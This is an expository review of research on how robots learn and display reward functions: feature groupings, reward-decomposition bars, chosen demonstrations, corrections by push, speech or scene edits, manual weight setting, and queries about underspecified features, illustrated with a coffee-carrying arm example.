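Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared many ways of displaying rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features grew, people's workload rose and their understanding fell. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but displays that gave all or nearly all of it came with higher workload. Grouping supported understanding better than anything except direct information. When rewards were complex, grouping also came with lower workload and better ratings.

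A kitchen robot with three features can therefore probably just list them. Grouping is worth considering when the list is long or the user is busy. Sanneman's thesis, which also varied how many tasks people had to do at once, found the same trade-off between complete information and workload across its experiments. It stresses that a grouping has to suit the task and the user.

The groupings in the earlier studies were made by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah wanted a program to produce them, and used a method called the information bottleneck. Their first test bed was a grid of 25 squares, each with a reward between −1 and 1, on which a person had to find the most rewarding path from a start square to a goal. The method sorts the squares into groups by maximising

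I(Y;Z) − λ·I(X;Z)

where X is the square, Y is its reward and Z is the group it belongs to. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards groupings from which a reader could tell what a square is worth. The second term, called complexity, charges for detail, and λ sets the price. A single group covering the whole grid has a complexity of 0 bits, while four equally large groups have a complexity of 2 bits. At a high price the method produces a few large groups, and at a low price it produces many small ones. Either way it tends to merge squares with similar rewards, because that loses the least information.

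A grouping's distortion measures how much information it loses, as the average squared error when someone guesses each square's reward from its group. Merging squares worth 0.8 and 0.6 gives a best guess of 0.7 for both and a distortion of 0.01. For squares worth 0.8 and −0.6, the best guess is 0.1 and the distortion is 0.49.

Good groupings usually have less distortion as they become more complex, which makes it hard to separate the effects of distortion and complexity. So the researchers also made deliberately unhelpful groupings, which divided the grid into vertical or horizontal strips regardless of reward and had more distortion at the same complexity. Three ways of grouping and five levels of complexity gave 15 possible displays for each grid, each with one to eight regions.

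Participants recruited online saw the groupings as heat maps. In one grid, the "Manhattan" grid, the reward was highest at a single square and fell steadily with the number of steps from it. The other grid had random rewards. Each participant worked with one display of each grid, took both tests of understanding and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Fifty-one people completed the study, and the researchers excluded six for failed attention checks or incomplete answers.

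A second study replaced locations with colours. A colour's reward varied with how much blue it contained, either smoothly or in eight steps. Participants had to plan a path that collected valuable samples. Forty-seven people completed the study, and the researchers excluded two. The table gives the correlations from both studies, where −1 means that one quantity always falls as the other rises.

| | Distortion and feature ranking | Distortion and best demonstration | Complexity and workload |
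|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Manhattan grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth reward | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped reward | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Distortion clearly hurt people's ability to rank. The evidence on workload is weaker, because only the random grid had a significant correlation on its own. When the researchers combined the two rewards in each study and allowed for some people rating everything as harder than others do, complexity significantly raised workload in both the grid and the colour study.

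The correlation of −0.97 means that rankings worsened almost perfectly in step with distortion, but people ranked poorly even when distortion was low. The straight line that Sanneman and colleagues fitted to both grids gives a feature ranking score of only 0.35 for a display with no distortion, about what someone would score by getting half the pairs right. The corresponding line for best demonstration gives 1.02, just above the maximum of 1. People could apparently find an excellent path across the heat map without being able to put the locations in order. Coarse groupings may account for some of the low ranking scores, because squares in the same group have the same colour and a reader can't tell which is worth more.

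In the colour study, distortion had no clear effect on the paths people chose. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some participants found the best path by luck even with a useless display, and participants had to translate the heat map onto a separate grid to plan their paths. If the translation was the problem, a robot should show its reward where it will act, for example by colouring each part of a table according to how heavily the reward function penalises going there.

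These studies do not connect squares on a grid to features such as uprightness. The information bottleneck merges things that have similar rewards, whether or not a person would group them together. On a kitchen table it might group the laptop with the sugar bowl, and no short label would describe both. The samples were also small. In the version published in 2024, Sanneman and colleagues explain that they recruited enough people to get at least three responses for each of the 15 combinations, which is enough to show a trend across all the displays but not which one is best.

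### Breaking down one decision

The best-known experiment on reward bars used a simple strategy game. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) trained a program to control a tank and choose which of four areas to attack. The program predicted its future score separately for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and attacked the area with the highest total. The researchers could show these predictions as bars, and could also show saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most affect a prediction.

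The researchers invited 124 people to the laboratory, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course on AI. One group saw the bars, another saw the maps, another saw both and a control group saw neither. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the tank would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, participants described how the program made decisions, and the researchers marked these descriptions for accuracy.

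Only the group that saw both bars and maps described the program significantly better than the control group (p = .005). Bars alone may still help, because each group had only about 30 people and the study could have missed a moderate benefit. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen bars with everyone who had not, the people who had seen bars gave significantly better descriptions (p = .0123). The same comparison for maps was not significant (p = .0858).

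The bars also helped some people find a fault, which is the main reason to want a readable reward. The program predicted large penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random and hit friendly targets, and its predictions still included the risk of such accidents after the random actions stopped. Eight participants noticed that these predicted penalties were exaggerated, and all eight had seen the bars. But about half of the 124 participants had seen the bars, and most of them did not mention the fault.

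Participants did not, however, get better at predicting the next move over the 14 decisions, whichever explanations they saw. At three decisions, people who saw both bars and maps did worst and the control group did best. In a fuller account of the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson and colleagues (2020) attribute this to information overload. At one of these decisions, a control group participant correctly guessed that the tank would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while someone with both explanations tried to combine several considerations and got it wrong.

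The bars did help in some cases. The tank ignored enemy tanks unless there was nothing else to attack, even when one was threatening a friendly city. In one such case 77 per cent of participants predicted wrongly, and most of those who predicted correctly had seen the bars. The bars showed that destroying a fort was worth more points, whereas people would naturally assume that the tank would defend its own side.

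This understanding took effort. Participants who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = .007). Participants had up to eight minutes for each decision after the first, but the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A robot arm carrying coffee would pass the laptop in seconds, so bars seem better suited to a user approving a plan beforehand or reviewing a decision afterwards than to one watching the arm move.

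In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested bars without saliency maps in two online studies, one with simulated motorway driving (127 people after screening) and one with the game Pacman (159 people). For each study, they trained programs with different top priorities, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane for the driving programs. Participants compared a program's goals two at a time and said which had the higher priority, much as in the feature ranking test. Those who saw bars did better than those who saw only videos, both in driving (p < .02) and in Pacman (p < .001).

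So bars can help without maps, at least for ranking priorities. But the task suited them unusually well, because the tallest bar often indicated the answer. In Pacman, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the same predicted rewards that the bars displayed. A participant could succeed by reading the chart without being able to say where Pacman would go next, and Septon and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict this.

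The Pacman study also shows why the bars can be more informative than a list of rewards. A program trained with rewards of 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost concentrated on the ordinary pills, because the maze contained so many of them. Someone who saw only the list would expect the program to chase ghosts. Unlike the list, the bars take into account how much of each feature is available, which affects the robot's priorities.

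Participants who saw bars gave better answers than those who watched videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. A designer who chose a display by asking users which one they found helpful would have missed the improvement.

### Choosing which behaviour to show

A robot that teaches people its objective by example has to choose its examples well. People learn much more about a car's reward by watching it cut in front of another car than by watching it drive down an empty motorway. On the empty road, it will stay in its lane at the speed limit no matter how much weight its reward gives to other drivers.

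Huang and colleagues had the robot choose examples by modelling what a viewer would learn from them. The model starts with many possible sets of weights. For each driving situation, the robot works out which sets the viewer would rule out after seeing its trajectory, and it picks the situation that leaves the viewer most likely to settle on the true weights. It then repeats this for the next example.

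The examples a robot shows depend on how well it assumes the viewer can reason. A perfect reasoner could rule out every wrong set of weights after one example, because even a tiny difference in trajectory would be enough evidence. A robot that assumes such a viewer therefore shows only one example. Huang and colleagues tried several models of less perfect viewers. In the most successful one, people rule out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different trajectory.

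The researchers tested the models online with 161 people after screening. Participants watched the chosen examples, then saw six new situations, each with four possible trajectories, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. This task is closer to what a passenger or a kitchen user needs than ranking features, because it involves judging behaviour in a new situation. Participants scored higher with the best forgiving model than with the perfect-reasoner model (p = .025). But when the researchers added a group that saw eight examples from random situations, the chosen examples were not significantly better than the random ones (p = .23).

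The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = .03). Performance depended instead on whether participants had seen each of the car's strategies. Those who saw the car merge in front of another car, but never saw it slow down and merge behind, tended to get a false idea of its reward and expect it always to merge in front. They did worse on merging behind than people who had seen no merging.

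Huang and colleagues therefore made the robot add examples until they covered every strategy. Participants whose examples were chosen with the viewer model and had full coverage beat the group with random examples (p = .049), but those who saw random examples with full coverage did not (p = .159). The first result is barely significant and would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence that one-sided examples mislead people is therefore stronger than the evidence that this way of choosing examples works.

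Septon and colleagues tried a simpler rule, which shows the moments when the program's choice of action matters most to its expected reward. These moments helped people rank the program's goals better than random moments did in Pacman (p = .002), but not in driving. They seemed most useful alongside bars when two priorities were close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people who saw bars and important moments were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for those who saw bars and random moments and 26 per cent or less for those who saw no bars.

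The same approach can work while the robot is still learning, because people also infer what it has learned from the trajectories it asks them to compare (*Here's What I've Learned*, 2021). For the finished coffee reward, Huang and colleagues' results suggest showing at least two tables: one where the robot carries the cup over the laptop, and one where the detour is short enough that the robot goes around the laptop. A user who saw only the second table would think the laptop was safe.

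## Correcting the weights by push, by word and by hand

Someone who sees a robot's arm heading for their laptop can push the arm aside, tell the robot to keep away, or raise the laptop weight in the robot's settings. The robot has to work out the new weights from a push or a remark, but a person using the settings has to work them out themselves.

### From a push to new weights

Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so someone who wants it to carry a cup lower has to keep pressing until the movement ends. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot instead treat the push as evidence that its reward is wrong, and change the reward during the task.

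A push acts on the arm at one moment, so the robot first has to guess what it implies for the rest of the trip. It bends its planned trajectory, ξ_R, in the direction of the push to get the trajectory that the person seems to want, ξ_H:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

U contains the force of the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so pushing one point also moves the nearby points, while the start and end stay fixed.

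The robot then looks for weights that would explain why someone prefers the bent path. It uses the noisily rational model, with a penalty for large changes because people avoid unnecessary effort. After an approximation that makes the calculation fast enough to run while the arm is moving, the logarithm of the probability of ξ_H is

θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²

The effort penalty, with strength λ, does not depend on the weights, so the robot can ignore it when comparing them. The remaining term would keep growing as the weights grew. To prevent this, the robot assumes that the right weights are probably close to its present ones, θ₀, and maximises

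θ·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

At the maximum, the slope with respect to θ is zero, so Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) equals (θ − θ₀)/α. Rearranging gives the update rule:

θ ← θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

A feature's weight goes up if the bent path has more of that feature than the planned path, and down if it has less. The size of the change depends on α. At each time step of the push, the robot updates the weights and plans a new trajectory with them.

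Suppose someone pushes the coffee arm away from the laptop and tilts the cup a little in the process. The bent path changes the feature totals by −0.2 for uprightness, +0.5 for distance from the laptop and −0.1 for closeness to the table. If α is 0.4, a single update gives the weights in the third row of this table:

| | Uprightness | Distance from the laptop | Closeness to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
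| Weight before the push | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Change in feature total | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Weight after updating all features | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Weight after updating one feature | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The laptop weight rises to 0.30, which is enough to send the arm around the laptop. The uprightness weight also drops to 0.52, though the person did not mean that spilling matters less. Even a perfectly steady push could cause this drop, because route B tilts the cup more than route A. A smaller α would reduce this side effect but also weaken the correction. With α at 0.1, the laptop weight would reach only 0.15, the arm would still pass over the laptop, and the person would have to push again.

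### Changing only the weight the person meant

Losey and colleagues dealt with such accidents by assuming that a person means to change one feature at a time. Ideally, the robot would calculate how changing each weight in turn would alter its best trajectory, then pick the feature whose weight had the effect that best matched the push, but this is too slow for a moving arm. They assumed instead that changing a weight mostly affects its own feature, so the robot only has to find the feature whose total changed most and update that weight. In the coffee example, that feature is the laptop, and the weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3.

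The robot chooses a feature again at each time step, so a person can still correct several features during one trip. The features must be on comparable scales, or the robot would always choose the one with the largest values. If the right feature isn't on the list, the robot will change the wrong weight unless it checks for pushes that fit none of its features.

### Tests on a real arm

Losey and colleagues ran two studies with a JACO arm carrying a cup. None of the participants had used that robot before. One study compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that gave way and then returned to its planned path. Ten people with technical backgrounds corrected a tilted cup, a cup that travelled too high and a cup that passed over a laptop, trying each task twice with each robot. The researchers chose the desired path and showed it to participants beforehand, because people's own preferences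 would have differed.

Participants pushed the learning robot with less force and for less time than the other robot, and the cup followed the desired path more closely (p < .0001 for each). On seven-point scales, they rated the learning robot 5.1 on average for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other robot, and 4.8 for collaboration, against 1.8.

However, participants did not find the learning robot's response to their corrections any easier to predict (4.7 against 4.9, p = .82). One said that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". This may be because, as in the coffee example, the arm keeps to its route until the laptop weight crosses a threshold, so a slightly harder push can suddenly change its route.

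This was an easy test of learning because the robot had only one weight to learn in each task, so it could not attribute a push to the wrong feature. The other study made that mistake possible. Twelve people, all but one with technical backgrounds, corrected a robot whose features were path length, distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In one task only the table weight was wrong, and in the other both the table and cup weights were wrong. Each participant did both tasks with a robot that updated every weight and with a robot that updated one at a time. The researchers told participants which features the robot had and how it learned, but not how to push it.

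When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought the robot's weights closer to the true ones (p < .0001). When only the table weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot did better on the angle of the cup, which had been right from the start, but ended up further from the correct height than the robot that updated everything (p < .001). Perhaps some pushes meant to lower the cup turned it more than they lowered it, so the one-at-a-time rule left the table weight unchanged.

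In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot moved its weights in the wrong direction less often. Participants also reported less need to undo what it had learned (p < .01). But they did not spend less time or force on pushing, or feel more successful, and the quality of the arm's actual path did not differ significantly overall between the two robots. The one-at-a-time rule therefore seems most useful when several weights are wrong, at least for a robot with three features that people find intuitive. Losey and colleagues caution that real tasks will have more features, some of them harder to understand.

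### Adding words to a push

A push away from a laptop might be about the laptop, the height of the cup or the person's lap. The words "keep away from my laptop" make clear which feature matters, but not how far away the robot should stay. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines pushes and words. When someone pushes and speaks, a language model receives the words, a description of the scene, the current weights and the changes in feature totals caused by the push. It first marks the features that the words concern, then proposes a shift, s, for each marked weight, with its confidence in that shift.

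QuickLAP hardly changes the unmarked weights. For a marked weight, its update rule amounts to an average of what the push suggests and what the words suggest:

change in weight = w·αΔΦ + (1 − w)·s, where w = σ² / (σ² + α)

ΔΦ is the change in the feature total, and σ² is the uncertainty of the proposed shift, which the robot calculates from the language model's confidence. In the coffee example, the push alone would raise the laptop weight by 0.2. Suppose the language model proposes 0.3 and σ² is 0.4, the same as α. The robot then weights the push and the words equally, so the laptop weight rises by 0.25, to 0.35, while the other two weights barely change. With full confidence from the language model, the robot would add the full 0.3, and with none it would use only the push.

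Abi Nader and colleagues tested this with simulated people and measured the squared error in the learned weights after putting them on a common scale. For a simulated arm avoiding a block, learning from pushes alone gave an error of 0.102, and QuickLAP gave 0.044. Using the words only to mark the relevant features gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the proposed shifts. In a driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, marking the features cut the error from 0.59 to 0.30, and the full method cut it to 0.08.

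A version that took its updates only from the language model did about as well as QuickLAP in these simulations. But the language model's input still included how the push had changed the feature totals, so this version did not rely on words alone. The simulated remarks were also easy to use, since they usually referred to something the robot had a feature for.

In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a Franka arm in the block-avoiding task using a joystick-like controller and a microphone. Both versions that used language learned more accurate weights than the version that used only pushes. Each correction took roughly three to six seconds to process, which may be too slow to stop an arm that is about to carry coffee over a laptop. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models could bring this below a second.

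They then showed 15 non-experts how a simulated car should drive and asked them to correct it with a steering wheel and their voice. QuickLAP's error was 0.46, compared with 0.58 for steering alone (p = .040) and 0.57 for the language-only version (p = .015). This reduction of about a fifth is far smaller than the reduction of over 70 per cent that the researchers report from their simulations. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features. In such cases QuickLAP relied more on the steering, which the language-only version could not do. The words could also make up for bad steering. When one participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, the words kept QuickLAP from the mistaken update that a robot learning only from steering typically makes.

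Participants found QuickLAP more understandable than learning from pushes alone (p = .023) and more collaborative (p = .029), and they ranked it above both alternatives. However, as in the JACO study, participants did not find the better learner significantly more predictable. They also did not find QuickLAP significantly easier to use.

QuickLAP changes weights but cannot add features. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* has the opposite limitation. If someone tells it to stay even further from the laptop, it checks whether it has a laptop feature but does not raise that feature's weight. A household robot would need to tell whether a remark calls for a new feature or a different weight, and handle both.

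### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A push also changes the arm's distance from everything on the table at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) avoids this by having the person change the scene instead. The robot repeats its movement in extended reality, a display that can add virtual objects to the user's surroundings, while the person moves a virtual laptop until the movement looks acceptable. Since the arm's path stays the same, only the laptop's new position can explain why the movement now looks acceptable.

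Their system, FERRET, learns features from recordings of these edits, much as FERL learns features when a person guides the arm. Ngui and colleagues tested it on a table where a cup stood beside the laptop. When the recordings showed the arm moving away, none of their models learned that the laptop was the problem, and all of them penalised the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood. When the recordings showed the laptop moving away instead, a model that measured each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned something close to the correct feature. Two models that inferred the relations between objects penalised too wide an area, and FERL could not connect the feature to the laptop.

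In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. FERL learned the same feature for open and closed cups because its input does not include attributes such as whether a cup is open. The two models that had penalised too wide an area did well, with almost no error for the closed cup. But this test used recordings of the arm, so it supports the new models and not the idea of editing the scene.

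The researchers made all the recordings themselves and have not yet run a user study. FERRET learns what the feature is but not how much weight it should have. The researchers plan to estimate the weight from edits in which the person stops as soon as the movement becomes acceptable. It is also unclear how often people would use this method with real objects, since someone who has moved their laptop out of the way no longer needs the robot to avoid it.

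### What the robot gains, and what the person might

In all these experiments, the features helped the robot learn without anyone looking at a weight, so a robot with no screen would benefit too. A robot can adjust the laptop term after a push without changing the others, or match the term to the word "laptop". Learning a weight also lets the robot use a correction later in the trip. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues, a robot that learned from pushes avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections, while one that only bent its path in the direction of each push needed more corrections.

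If the robot updated every weight after the coffee push, a person who could see the weights would see uprightness fall from 0.60 to 0.52 and could object before the cup tilted. But the display could also mislead them, because uprightness would still count for twice as much as closeness to the table, as it did before the push. If they put uprightness back to 0.60 and left the table weight at 0.26, the robot would become more willing to carry the cup high. None of the studies of pushing displayed the weights, so we can't tell from them which effect would be more common.

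### Setting the weights by hand

Editing a weight directly removes the guesswork about what a push meant. The person raises the laptop weight and leaves the others alone. But they have to know which weight to change and by how much, which is hard even for experts.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent in a small grid world. The agent should spend as little time as possible hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. The reward has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Even so, 53 per cent of the participants submitted a reward for which, in at least one layout of the grid, the highest-scoring behaviour was not the behaviour they wanted.

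One expert gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, as the best situation, −1 for being both, as the worst, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the agent does best by standing at the water and drinking forever, because it keeps collecting the 0.3. Most of the experts (83 per cent) judged each situation in isolation like this, although an agent adds up its rewards over time.

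People who edit the coffee reward could easily make the same mistake. A positive weight on uprightness rewards the robot for every moment it holds the cup level, so the robot could get more reward by taking longer, unless the designer fixes the trip's duration or penalises long trips.

Whether the experts' rewards worked also depended on where the food and water were. 83 per cent of the rewards worked when the two were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. Someone who adjusts the laptop weight until the arm behaves well with the laptop in one place could likewise find that the arm misbehaves when the laptop is moved.

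Trial and error, the normal way to design a reward, did not reliably correct these mistakes. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of the 24 experts had used it for their most recent reward. In the grid world, the researchers examined 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had rejected a reward that performed much better than their submission with at least one standard learning algorithm. They had judged each reward by how well an agent happened to learn from it. A robot's user could make a similar mistake by blaming the weights when the planning software fails to find the best route.

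Feedback may help people set the weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, set eight weights for a simulated lunar lander. Participants watched pairs of landings and learned which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Whenever they changed a weight, they all saw each landing's new total reward. Six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences.

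Landers trained on the finished rewards touched down on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the participant had seen the score, and 20 per cent if not (p = .042). The groups had only six and five people, so the size of this benefit is very uncertain. But the score mostly summarised information that both groups already had, which suggests that people struggle to combine many separate numbers into a judgement about their weights. Participants with the score still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

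Experts can also have trouble recognising a good reward function that someone else has written. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose between reward functions. When they could see only the functions, 55 per cent did no better than chance at choosing the one that would produce better behaviour. Three participants chose perfectly, so the task was possible, but spending longer on it did not help the others. Most participants preferred to see an alignment score and a visualisation alongside the functions.

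Editing reward code gives people more freedom but more ways to make mistakes. It is also slow to study when an agent learns from the reward, because the agent must be retrained after each edit. Muslimani and colleagues point out that this rules out interactive user studies of most reward design tools, including those in which a language model writes the code. They let participants read pseudocode for the features but change only the weights. The coffee robot would be faster to study, because its planner could redraw the route shortly after someone moves a slider, letting them see whether the edit had changed anything.

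In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 participants, eight of them new to reinforcement learning, used sliders to set up the training of simulated human bodies and generally found them intuitive. The experiments with experts show why this is weak evidence that the resulting rewards are good. Another approach is to let people write rules and have the robot refine them. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), participants defined traffic rules for a mobile robot, then repeatedly chose between two paths. The robot revised the specification based on these choices, so participants did not make the final adjustments by editing numbers.

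No published study appears to have asked ordinary users to read a robot's current weights, find the one that is wrong and change it. The closest is *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan recruited 30 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Participants moved sliders to set the weights for a simulated agent crossing a coloured grid. The researchers ran a similar study with a robot arm that had to move around a person and some fragile objects. In the grid study, participants saw the path they had to produce, so they did not have to diagnose a fault or decide what they wanted.

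Ratner and colleagues compared two ways of setting the weights. Participants either looked for one set of weights that worked in every training environment, or set the weights separately for each environment for a computer to combine. Across both studies, setting them separately took 51 per cent less time and reduced the reward lost in new environments by 70 per cent. Participants also found it easier. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the features.

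The computer combines the answers by treating each set of weights as evidence about what the person wants in that environment. If someone sets the weights for a table with no laptop, their laptop weight has no effect on the robot's path, so the computer learns nothing from it. This makes sensible use of imperfect answers, but it complicates the idea of a reward that people can read and edit, because the robot acts on an average over many plausible rewards, and the weights in that average may not match any the person entered.

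## Asking about features the teaching left unclear

If a robot's display shows a weight near zero for the laptop, the person who taught the robot may not care how close the coffee gets to the laptop. They may also care, but have been concentrating on the cup and passed the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot learns a low weight in both cases, so someone reading the display can't tell which is true, and the robot can find out only by asking.

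A feature is underspecified when the robot has it but the teaching so far doesn't settle its weight. Merker and colleagues point out that demonstrating a task takes concentration, and that few people attend equally to the cup, the table, the laptop and a bystander. The scene can also leave a weight unclear, for example if an obstacle stands at the edge of the table, where the arm rarely goes. Demonstrations can also be uneven because the person keeps away from the laptop only when the cup is full. In that case the robot needs the calibrated features of Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, not a better estimate of the laptop feature's weight.

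The usual noisily rational model can't represent neglect of a single feature, because it has one number, β, for how consistent the person is overall. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …)

β₁ measures how much attention the person paid to the first feature. Only the product of weight and attention affects the demonstrations. If a person's laptop weight is 0.3 but they pay the laptop no attention, the product is 0.3 × 0 = 0. It is also zero for an attentive person who doesn't care about the laptop, since 0 × 50 = 0. More demonstrations of the same kind could never distinguish these two people.

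Researchers had asked people about individual features before. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about features to the usual comparisons between two trajectories of a simulated car, and found the correct reward in fewer rounds. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) asked people to compare examples feature by feature as well as overall. Merker and colleagues add a way for the robot to work out which feature to ask about.

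### Finding the unclear feature

Their method, published in May 2026, relies on people keeping a feature steady when they are trying to control it. Suppose five demonstrations of the coffee task have these feature values:

| | Demonstrations 1 to 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.95 | 0.00013 |
| Distance from the laptop | 0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.093 |

The variance is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, divided by 4 instead of 5 because the mean comes from the same five values. The laptop's variance is about 700 times that of uprightness, which suggests the person was watching the cup and not the laptop.

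The raw numbers can mislead, though. If the arm can hardly tilt the cup on this trip, uprightness would stay between 0.93 and 0.96 even if nobody was paying attention to it. Distance from the laptop depends on where each trip starts and ends, so it would vary somewhat even for the most careful demonstrator. The robot needs to know how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they don't.

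Merker and colleagues get these reference values from simulation. For every combination of features, they create a simulated demonstrator who attends to those features and ignores the others. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and record each feature's variance. This gives two distributions of variance for each feature, one from demonstrators who attend to it and one from those who ignore it. The robot compares the variance it observed with both.

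Suppose a laptop variance of 0.093 is four times as likely if the person neglected the laptop as if they paid attention to it, and an uprightness variance of 0.00013 is ten times as likely if they paid attention to uprightness as if they neglected it. If the robot starts by treating neglect and attention as equally likely for each feature, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is 73 per cent. The probability that they neglected nothing is 18 per cent, and the probability that they neglected uprightness, with or without the laptop, is 9 per cent. The robot acts on the most probable answer, so in this example it would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

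The number of combinations doubles with every feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight. Many features also vary widely because nobody cares about them. Before looking at the variances, the robot therefore asks a language model, GPT-5.2, whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task. In the simulated coffee scene, this step is meant to remove irrelevant objects such as the apple. The prompt includes an instruction to reject any feature whose importance is unclear. This limits the number of questions, but the robot would probably never ask about an unusual concern, such as keeping coffee away from one particular bowl.

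The method can also miss a feature that the demonstrations neglected because of how the scene was arranged. If the laptop sat in the far corner during every demonstration, the arm would pass it at much the same distance each time. The variance would be low, and the robot could mistake this for careful teaching unless its reference simulations used the same layout. The method cannot detect a feature the robot doesn't represent, since there are no values to calculate a variance from.

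Once the robot has chosen to ask about the laptop, it tells the person that it is uncertain how to behave around the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns from the old and new demonstrations together, but with different attention values. For the old ones, it sets β low for the laptop and high for the other features, so the person's earlier carelessness about distance from the laptop barely affects the laptop weight. For the new ones, it does the reverse, so a person who tilts the cup while showing how to avoid the laptop doesn't undo what the robot has learned about keeping the cup upright.

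Simulated people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one of the four relevant features, then up to five new ones. Whichever feature they had neglected, asking about unclear features worked better than asking about randomly chosen ones. Neglecting the table did little harm at first, because trajectories that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. An unclear weight therefore doesn't always cause bad behaviour, so a robot that asks about every unclear weight will sometimes take up a person's time for little gain.

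### Corrections from twelve people

Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to teach a real Franka arm to carry a mug across a table. Each participant worked under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the rollout condition, it first carried the mug according to its current reward. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations to a robot that was uncertain about distance from people and three to one that was uncertain about the laptop.

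The researchers combined each set of three new demonstrations with a fixed set of initial ones and learned a reward from them. They scored it by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward, scaled by the range from the worst test trajectory to the best. They then calculated how much the new demonstrations had changed this score.

| | Change in score | Workload (0 to 100) | Participants who preferred it |
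|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation condition did significantly better than each of the other two (p < .001), in which the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse than before. The improvement was small, about 2 per cent of the range between the worst and best trajectories.

However, the robot used the separate attention values only in the explanation condition, and learned in the ordinary way from demonstrations in the other two conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three, the differences between conditions were no longer significant (all p ≥ .183), although the explanation condition still scored slightly higher. When they removed the weighting from the explanation condition, its score fell from +0.021 to −0.017, almost exactly the unguided result.

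They defend the unequal treatment because a robot that has just asked about the laptop has reason to assume that the next demonstrations concern the laptop, while a robot that has said nothing does not. This is reasonable, but the unequal treatment means that the study supports the combination of question and weighting, and gives only weak evidence that hearing the feature's name led people to give more useful demonstrations. A robot that made the same diagnosis and reweighted the demonstrations without saying anything might do nearly as well. With 12 participants, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit from the explanation itself.

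The explanation did change what people emphasised. Each condition covered 24 tasks, two per participant. According to the published version of the study, participants given an explanation said they had emphasised the unclear feature in 23 tasks, and in 12 of those they had emphasised only that feature. Without guidance, they said they had emphasised it in 20 tasks, always along with other features. After watching the robot, they said they had emphasised it in only 15, so seeing the robot's mistakes seems to have led some people to try to correct the wrong problem.

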